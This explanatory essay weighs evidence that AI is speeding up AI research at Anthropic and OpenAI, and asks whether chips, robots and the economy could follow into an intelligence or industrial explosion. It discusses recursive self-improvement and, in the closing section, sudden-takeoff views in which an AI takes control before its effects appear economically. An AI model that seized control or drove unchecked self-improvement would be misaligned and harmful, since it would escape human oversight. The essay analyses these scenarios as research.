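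An index score has no meaningful doubling time, but we can roughly convert its growth into a doubling time for effective compute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the current trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, effective compute used to double every three and a half months and now doubles about every eight weeks. Part of this growth comes from additional chips. The conversion also counts gains from reinforcement learning as extra compute, so it is only a rough guide.

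METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. Other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

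Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave a simpler account, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader abilities is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models already score close to the maximum), which makes further progress harder to measure.

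Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment before publication. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

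Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can still look at the AECI scores and argue about the slope, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, or whether some bottleneck is likely to slow progress soon. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the assessment only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

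The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially valuable because the true rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. Anthropic has such estimates and METR has seen them, but they are not public.

Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

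METR disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

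### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from both software and chips. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and chips still contribute one, software has to contribute three, which is three times its earlier rate. If software originally supplied two thirds of the progress, it has to reach 2.5 times its earlier rate. Cotra widens the range to between two and three, because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

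Cotra assumes, as in Davidson and Houlden's simple model, that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for the research itself, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. On that assumption, if compute stays fixed, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring and additional compute used to make up for the growing difficulty, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary labour speed-up would be about tenfold.

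| Step | Main assumption | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right | About 2 times |
| Software progress | Growth in training compute hasn't sped up | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour at the start of the acceleration | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1 | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour today | Ideas have become harder to find since then | About 10 times |

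A tenfold speed-up would be more valuable than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

The first two steps after METR's estimate are sound arithmetic, but they magnify any error in the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the same calculation gives an initial labour speed-up of between two and three.

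The elasticity matters just as much. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.67, tripling research speed takes about 42 times the labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research speed. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, a sixfold increase in labour is enough to triple it. If AI labour has tripled the pace of software progress at Anthropic, and compute for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, the tightest versions of the compute bottleneck must be wrong.

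Cotra finds some support for the tenfold estimate in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now speed them up about 12-fold. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

If better models speed up the researchers further, and the researchers then produce better models sooner, the speed-up compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than most projections by outside researchers, including *AI 2027*. The extrapolation holds only if the self-improvement loop keeps accelerating, which is a much stronger claim than that AI has doubled the pace once.

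### A one-time jump?

A one-time change could have produced the same rise in scores. Anthropic might have made one exceptional model and then continued at its old pace from a higher level. Or a new training method might have raised the pace once, without AI doing much of the work.

The exceptional model would be Claude Mythos Preview, from a family above Anthropic's Opus models. Zinner notes that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested that this model produced a one-time jump. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models alone, but says unreleased models rule it out because their scores continue the steeper trend. Including those models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

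A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. If the change of slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, the figure is 1.69. So a jump could explain part of the measured acceleration, but the pace would still have increased considerably. All such fits rest on a few models with large error bars.

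A new training method is harder to rule out. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares individual companies' ECI scores in a comment on METR's assessment, added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but became roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speed-up, it may also have caused Anthropic's, with Anthropic adopting the method later.

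Epoch AI's findings fit this explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Three of the four measures it examined sped up around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows models only five attempts and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

METR has seen far more of Anthropic's data than nostalgebraist has, which is a good reason to take its 80% figure seriously. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have kept it going as the easy gains ran out.

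If AI assistance contributed little, the faster pace may not last. dprkay points out that reinforcement learning already seems to take a very large share of training compute, a share that perhaps can't double again. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, beginning with GPT-3.5. He writes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern.

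All 13 losses come from the same test text, which OpenAI took from its own code and kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the newer model about 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when losses fall to around 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki doesn't know which ones, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

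Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. Any acceleration is surprising, because scaling laws imply that steady exponential growth in compute brings smaller reductions each year.

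Much of the contrast comes from the flat stretch before 2026. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones were longer, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI describes the amount of test text as small.

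The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats a more ordinary explanation as the default. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a new model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had solved its problems with large training runs by then, it could have applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using chips that were already available.

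Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of 0.76 about three and a half years later, or roughly 0.04 a year. This average is about twice the rate of the slow period and a quarter of the recent rate. If the recent burst is mostly delayed work, the rate should soon fall back towards this average. AI may still have contributed to the burst by solving the problems with large runs.

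Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives some support to gw's explanation. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic should probably show a clearer acceleration, since its researchers also use AI heavily.

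The levels of the two curves aren't comparable. The companies used different test texts, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Kaplan stresses that neither curve reflects reinforcement learning.

Capability scores show no corresponding acceleration in early 2026, either on the ECI or on METR's own index, the MCI, which METR uses in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a short note. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes.

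If this is right, OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better reasoning until 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026. Its capability scores could then rise steadily even as its loss suddenly began falling faster, and the break in the loss curve would reflect a change in the source of progress more than in its overall speed. The note's explanation is only a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

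### Code, tokens and staff surveys

The AI companies' own figures suggest much larger effects. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. They now hand over hours of work at a time to AI agents, which can run code and delegate to other agents. Anthropic adds that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people.

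Eight times as much code can produce much less than eight times as much progress, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day on code and the other half deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If coding becomes eight times as fast and everything else stays the same, a project that took 16 days now takes nine, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed. Demirer and colleagues observed the same shortfall outside the AI industry, where code changes rose far more than software releases.

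Code volume can also rise without any benefit. When code takes almost no effort to write, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a chart that somebody will look at once. An AI agent that writes 300 lines where a careful programmer would have written 100 also raises the total, though the program does nothing more. In research, the most valuable change may be a few lines long.

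Spending on AI is a similarly limited measure. According to dprkay's reading of a graph published by OpenAI, a researcher there at the 90th percentile of usage consumed about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That would come to nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days. The figure shows that researchers find AI useful enough to use on a large scale, but it does not measure how much they discover with it. Even if OpenAI's real cost is only a tenth of this, dprkay expects that spending could double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable.

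Surveying researchers avoids the problem of counting code but has problems of its own. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that AI was not close to automating the company's research. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unsuitable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". These errors didn't favour a large speed-up, but they show that such surveys can establish little.

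Staff may also understand the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one demanding interpretation of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported, in which AI would help the company as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely. Someone who finishes a particular programming task in a quarter of the time might still honestly answer "four times".

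The more recent 12-fold figure is ambiguous in the same way. Taken literally, it would be close to the gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated the loop would have needed to sustain itself by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. But staff gave the figure for newer internal models, and the loop would need a larger gain by then.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

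1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can meet the threshold before the doubling appears in its models.

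In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR had read and which put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

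METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

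On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of an existing twofold speed-up than it might appear, though it does show that the company, which has seen the redacted data, expects one.

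### Faster progress or continuing acceleration?

Neither the threshold nor METR's central estimate shows whether progress will keep getting faster. A company that moves from 15 index points a year to 29 and stays there has roughly doubled its pace once. Effective compute then doubles in about half the time it used to, but from then on every doubling takes the same amount of time. An intelligence explosion requires the doubling times to keep shrinking.

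The three best-documented accelerations don't yet form such a pattern:

| Quantity | Models covered | When the pace changed | Pace afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score | Leading models from all developers | April 2024 | About 2 times |
| AECI score | Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's models | February 2026 | About 7 times |

Each row describes a different measure and a different group of models, so we can't multiply the figures together. If a single loop had been speeding up the whole industry, the ECI should have accelerated again in 2026, and so far it hasn't. But industry averages might not show a loop that has started inside one or two companies and affects unreleased models first.

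However, a straight line on the AECI graph is not evidence that the loop is weak. As Cotra's argument implies, research gets harder more quickly when progress is faster. If neither hiring nor growth in compute has sped up, AI has to contribute more every month to hold the pace at twice its old level. A steady pace could therefore mean that the feedback is so far only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty.

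dprkay suspects that the pace was only about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached two more recently. Several straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to growth faster than exponential. That fits the data, but so does a single change of slope with some noise.

Future measurements should distinguish between the two possibilities, though not immediately. Suppose that in one scenario Anthropic's pace stays at twice its old level, and in the other it doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress, since the first doubling came with about two years' worth. The table shows how much progress each scenario brings, in years at the old pace.

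| Months from now | Pace stays at twice the old level | Pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 years' worth | 1.2 years' worth |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 17 | 2.8 | 11.6 |

After six months, the two scenarios differ by only three or four points on Anthropic's index, a gap that one unusually good model could produce. By the time the difference is obvious, the accelerating scenario is only months from the point where its formula reaches infinity. That scenario extrapolates from a single doubling, so it is not a forecast. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic removed the details of that analysis from the public version.

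## Could chips, factories and the economy double that fast too?

Any acceleration inside an AI company still depends on chips that other companies design and manufacture. AI could speed up that work too, by designing better chips and running the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software, chip design and chip production together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That is 66 to 100 doublings, which would take 66 to 100 years at one doubling a year but less than four years at one every two weeks.

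Unlike better software, a better chip design does nothing for the chips a company already owns. Suppose factories add half as many chips each year as already exist, and a new design doubles the speed of each new chip. After a year of production, total computing power is twice its starting level, which is only a third more than the 1.5 times it would have reached under the old design. Expanding production is slower still, since it takes new factories and the specialised machines inside them.

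The memory chip shortage of 2026 gives some idea of how supply responds at present. According to IDC figures reported by Android Authority in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC, a market researcher, expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year and again in 2027. So AI companies have got much of their memory by outbidding other buyers, but a buyer who already has half of the supply can double its share only once before it has to wait for new factories. People still build and run those factories, so the shortage doesn't show how fast automated ones could expand.

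### Two fading loops that accelerate together

Better chips and better software each increase the number of AI researchers, who can then improve both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified version of the argument uses r, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips. Each doubling of research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip quality. Both figures are below 1, so progress in either one alone would slow down. But the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip quality, and that product doubles 1.2 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

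Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, assumes that software research is fully automated and research in other sectors is only 5% automated. The equations reach infinity within six years.

Even 5% could make a difference because chips have had unusually high returns to research, with about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If a doubling of AI labour adds 0.05 doublings to chip research effort, it brings 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings of chip quality. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fade on its own, but adding 0.25 raises the total to 1.05, just enough to accelerate.

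A small error could move a sum that close to 1 to the other side of it, and the five doublings come from decades in which the industry also built increasingly expensive factories. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious, because they think power, capital or the wider economy could limit growth in the supply of chips. Still, showing that r is below 1 for software rules out only an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, not a slower one that includes hardware.

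### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Factories can make machines but not workers, so doubling the number of factories would achieve little without more people to run them. Robots would remove that limit. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could then grow using today's production methods.

The calculation uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each one holds. Suppose that machines and buildings worth $100 can produce, after repairs, another $60 worth in a year, in the right mix. If all of it goes into further expansion, output doubles in about 14 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical series, adds the obstacles one at a time:

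| What the calculation includes | Doubling time of output, with round-the-clock work and normal downtime | With no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and of compute to run them | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 14 months | 9 months |
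| Some output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

The robots themselves hardly limit how fast output doubles. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves its purchase price in wages in about six weeks. Output doubles far more slowly because steelworks, power stations and buildings have to double as well.

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because capital tied up in an unfinished building could have been reproducing itself elsewhere. If every structure took two years to become useful, the growth rate in the second row of the table would fall by more than a third, even with no delay for equipment. Binder thinks a robot workforce could build a factory in three to six months. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay would be about half as long.

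These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today but 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Binder therefore expects the first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then about two more to double again. Until supply caught up, investors would bid up the prices of machinery and other physical goods, much as AI companies have done with memory.

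*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, reaches a similar figure through a different argument. In the first stage they describe, AI directs human workers and output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then copy themselves about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar argue that very small machines might eventually replicate in days or weeks. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that self-replicating machines would bring much faster growth.

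Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results are sensitive to a small change in one assumption. If doubling all the machines exactly doubles output, growth continues at the same rate, but if it adds even slightly less output, growth eventually slows. This is correct, but growth can take a long time to slow much. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.9 instead of 1. Each doubling of capital then lowers its growth rate by only 7%, so capital grows a thousandfold before the rate halves.

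A harder question is whether full automation will happen. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to establish how likely it is. Binder's reply to one version of this worry is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that task.

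### Robots in 2026

Robot production starts from a very low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing because they couldn't yet do much useful work. Production of four-legged robots, which are used in inspection and security, doubled every ten months. Production of industrial robot arms, an established product, took eight years to double.

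Wartime production shows how fast industry can grow when money is not a constraint. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Production of tanks and synthetic rubber doubled every five to six months. These are the fastest cases in the comparison, and they relied partly on converting existing factories. Even so, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing.

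A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went to humanoids. If demand became practically unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million robots a year would take over only a small part of it.

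These forecasts assume that people run the expansion, and they don't include robots building robots. They describe the period before the industrial loop starts, and that period could add years to any timetable that begins when capable AI arrives.

### What sets the floor?

A machine can't reproduce faster than it can make its own weight in machines, plus everything those machines need. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this limit for individual industries. The machine-tool industry would need about 29 days of its output to replace all the machine tools that its expansion requires, both directly and through its suppliers. The figure is about 19 days for iron and steel, about 10 days for computing, and 1.6 years for electricity from ordinary solar farms, the longest of any industry listed.

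Energy is therefore the first obstacle to faster doubling. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that depends on such panels can't grow faster than they supply the energy to make more, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films with a light-absorbing layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. The system, including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. Energy supply could double every 16 days, counting the factories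 that make the parts and the time it takes to build them. Other versions range from 9 to 23 days. If materials spend up to twelve days in transit at every step, the range is about ten days to a month.

The design needs solar cells that nobody makes at scale yet, and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. More importantly, the economy might not be able to grow as fast as energy production. In Binder's model of present-day technology, making all energy free would shorten the fastest possible doubling of output only from about seven months to five and a half, with steel and machine tools then limiting growth. Chips matter most for a loop that is supposed to produce more AI, and Binder suspects that complex products with long supply chains, such as chips and robots, could be harder to speed up than energy or bulk materials. However, Binder finds these products difficult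 to analyse from first principles.

Raw materials would run short later. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and electrifying with today's methods would push doubling times closer to two years. Metals are less of a problem because mining is about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth.

Land sets a firmer limit. Covering all of it with Binder's solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times what the world uses now. Energy use could therefore double just over eight times, which would take about four months at one doubling every two weeks. If growth sped up gradually, it might never get that fast on Earth. For example, if energy use first doubled in a year and each later doubling took 20% less time, the eighth doubling would end after about four years. The ninth would take two months, but there isn't enough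 land to complete it. Output could keep growing if each product used less energy or if industry moved into space.

### What do fast-breeding organisms prove?

The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, using sunlight, water and dissolved chemicals, so the laws of physics don't require self-replication to take months.

Algae are much weaker evidence about how fast factories could double. An alga makes all its parts inside one cell from ingredients that drift past, so it doesn't need supplies shipped over long distances. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. A machine that could do these things would need wires, supports and storage, which account for most of the energy the solar design requires. Very small machines that worked entirely on the spot could avoid some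 of this energy use, and Binder can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days. But these machines would have to make everything an economy needs without moving power or materials very far.

Good conditions don't last long either. A single cell that doubled every two hours would have more than 16 million descendants after two days, and the pond would soon run out of light or nutrients.

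### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson arrived at doublings in weeks without assuming anything about robots. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. People lived near subsistence for most of that time, so the estimates are based largely on population. Hanson found that growth was roughly exponential within each era and more than a hundred times as fast as in the era before.

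| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal evolution | Largest brain size | 34 million years | unknown |
| Foraging | World output | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | World output | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 times |

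Hanson suggests that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough. It starts as a small sector inside the old economy, and overall growth speeds up when that sector becomes dominant. Automated factories would fit this pattern. But Hanson also notes that most sectors that grow faster than the economy eventually slow to its pace.

Three eras are a very small sample. They provide only two changes of speed, and Hanson gets a third by comparing the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains. Three similar numbers, one of which measures something else, are weak evidence that a fourth will be similar.

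The 6.3 years is also an estimate of the doubling time that industrial growth is approaching, since output was then doubling about every 15 years. In Hanson's model, the industrial era became dominant around 2020, when output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year, but it actually grew by about 3%. Hanson's later essay, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, gives rounded doubling times of 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years for successive eras. Applying the two speed-ups between those eras to the 15 years gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and nearly three months.

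Another model in the same paper adds four exponential curves and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It puts the next doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, while Hanson's preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's own estimate has also changed. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put it between one month and four years, while the abstract of another version of the paper gives an estimate of days.

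The eras may not be separate. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that modern growth could come from continuous acceleration instead of a new mode. The best-fitting curve of that kind in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, so the simplest version of this idea fits worse than separate modes do. But the data for prehistory are so thin that a good fit is weak evidence.

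Hanson's argument is most useful against the assumption that economic growth must stay at a few per cent a year. A farmer who extrapolated from the previous five thousand years would have ruled out the industrial economy. The history gives much less reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks in particular, and Hanson admits that it is hard to see in detail how an economy could grow that fast.

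### Four years before one?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and sudden if it doesn't. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects a gradual one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious.

The test is about the period before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, so people will have some years of obvious change in which to react. In a sudden takeoff, the economy looks fairly normal until very powerful AI arrives.

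AI Impacts, a research project, looked for past periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, as farming spread. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard. Hanson's curves also show a sharp transition to farming and a smooth one to industry.

Whether AI passes the test depends on how fast its output grows. A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of AI that can fully replace human labour and whose output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's output grows from almost nothing to the human level. Together with ordinary growth, this already doubles the economy, so the takeoff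 counts as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, it would add only about 12% to the economy in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

Binder's build-out would probably be slow in Christiano's sense, because the first doubling takes several years and only later ones take about a year. A software explosion could be over before the build-out began, with world output hardly changed. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff don't predict an economic boom, because they think an AI could take control before its effects appeared in the statistics. In that case, there would be no four-year doubling to serve as a warning.
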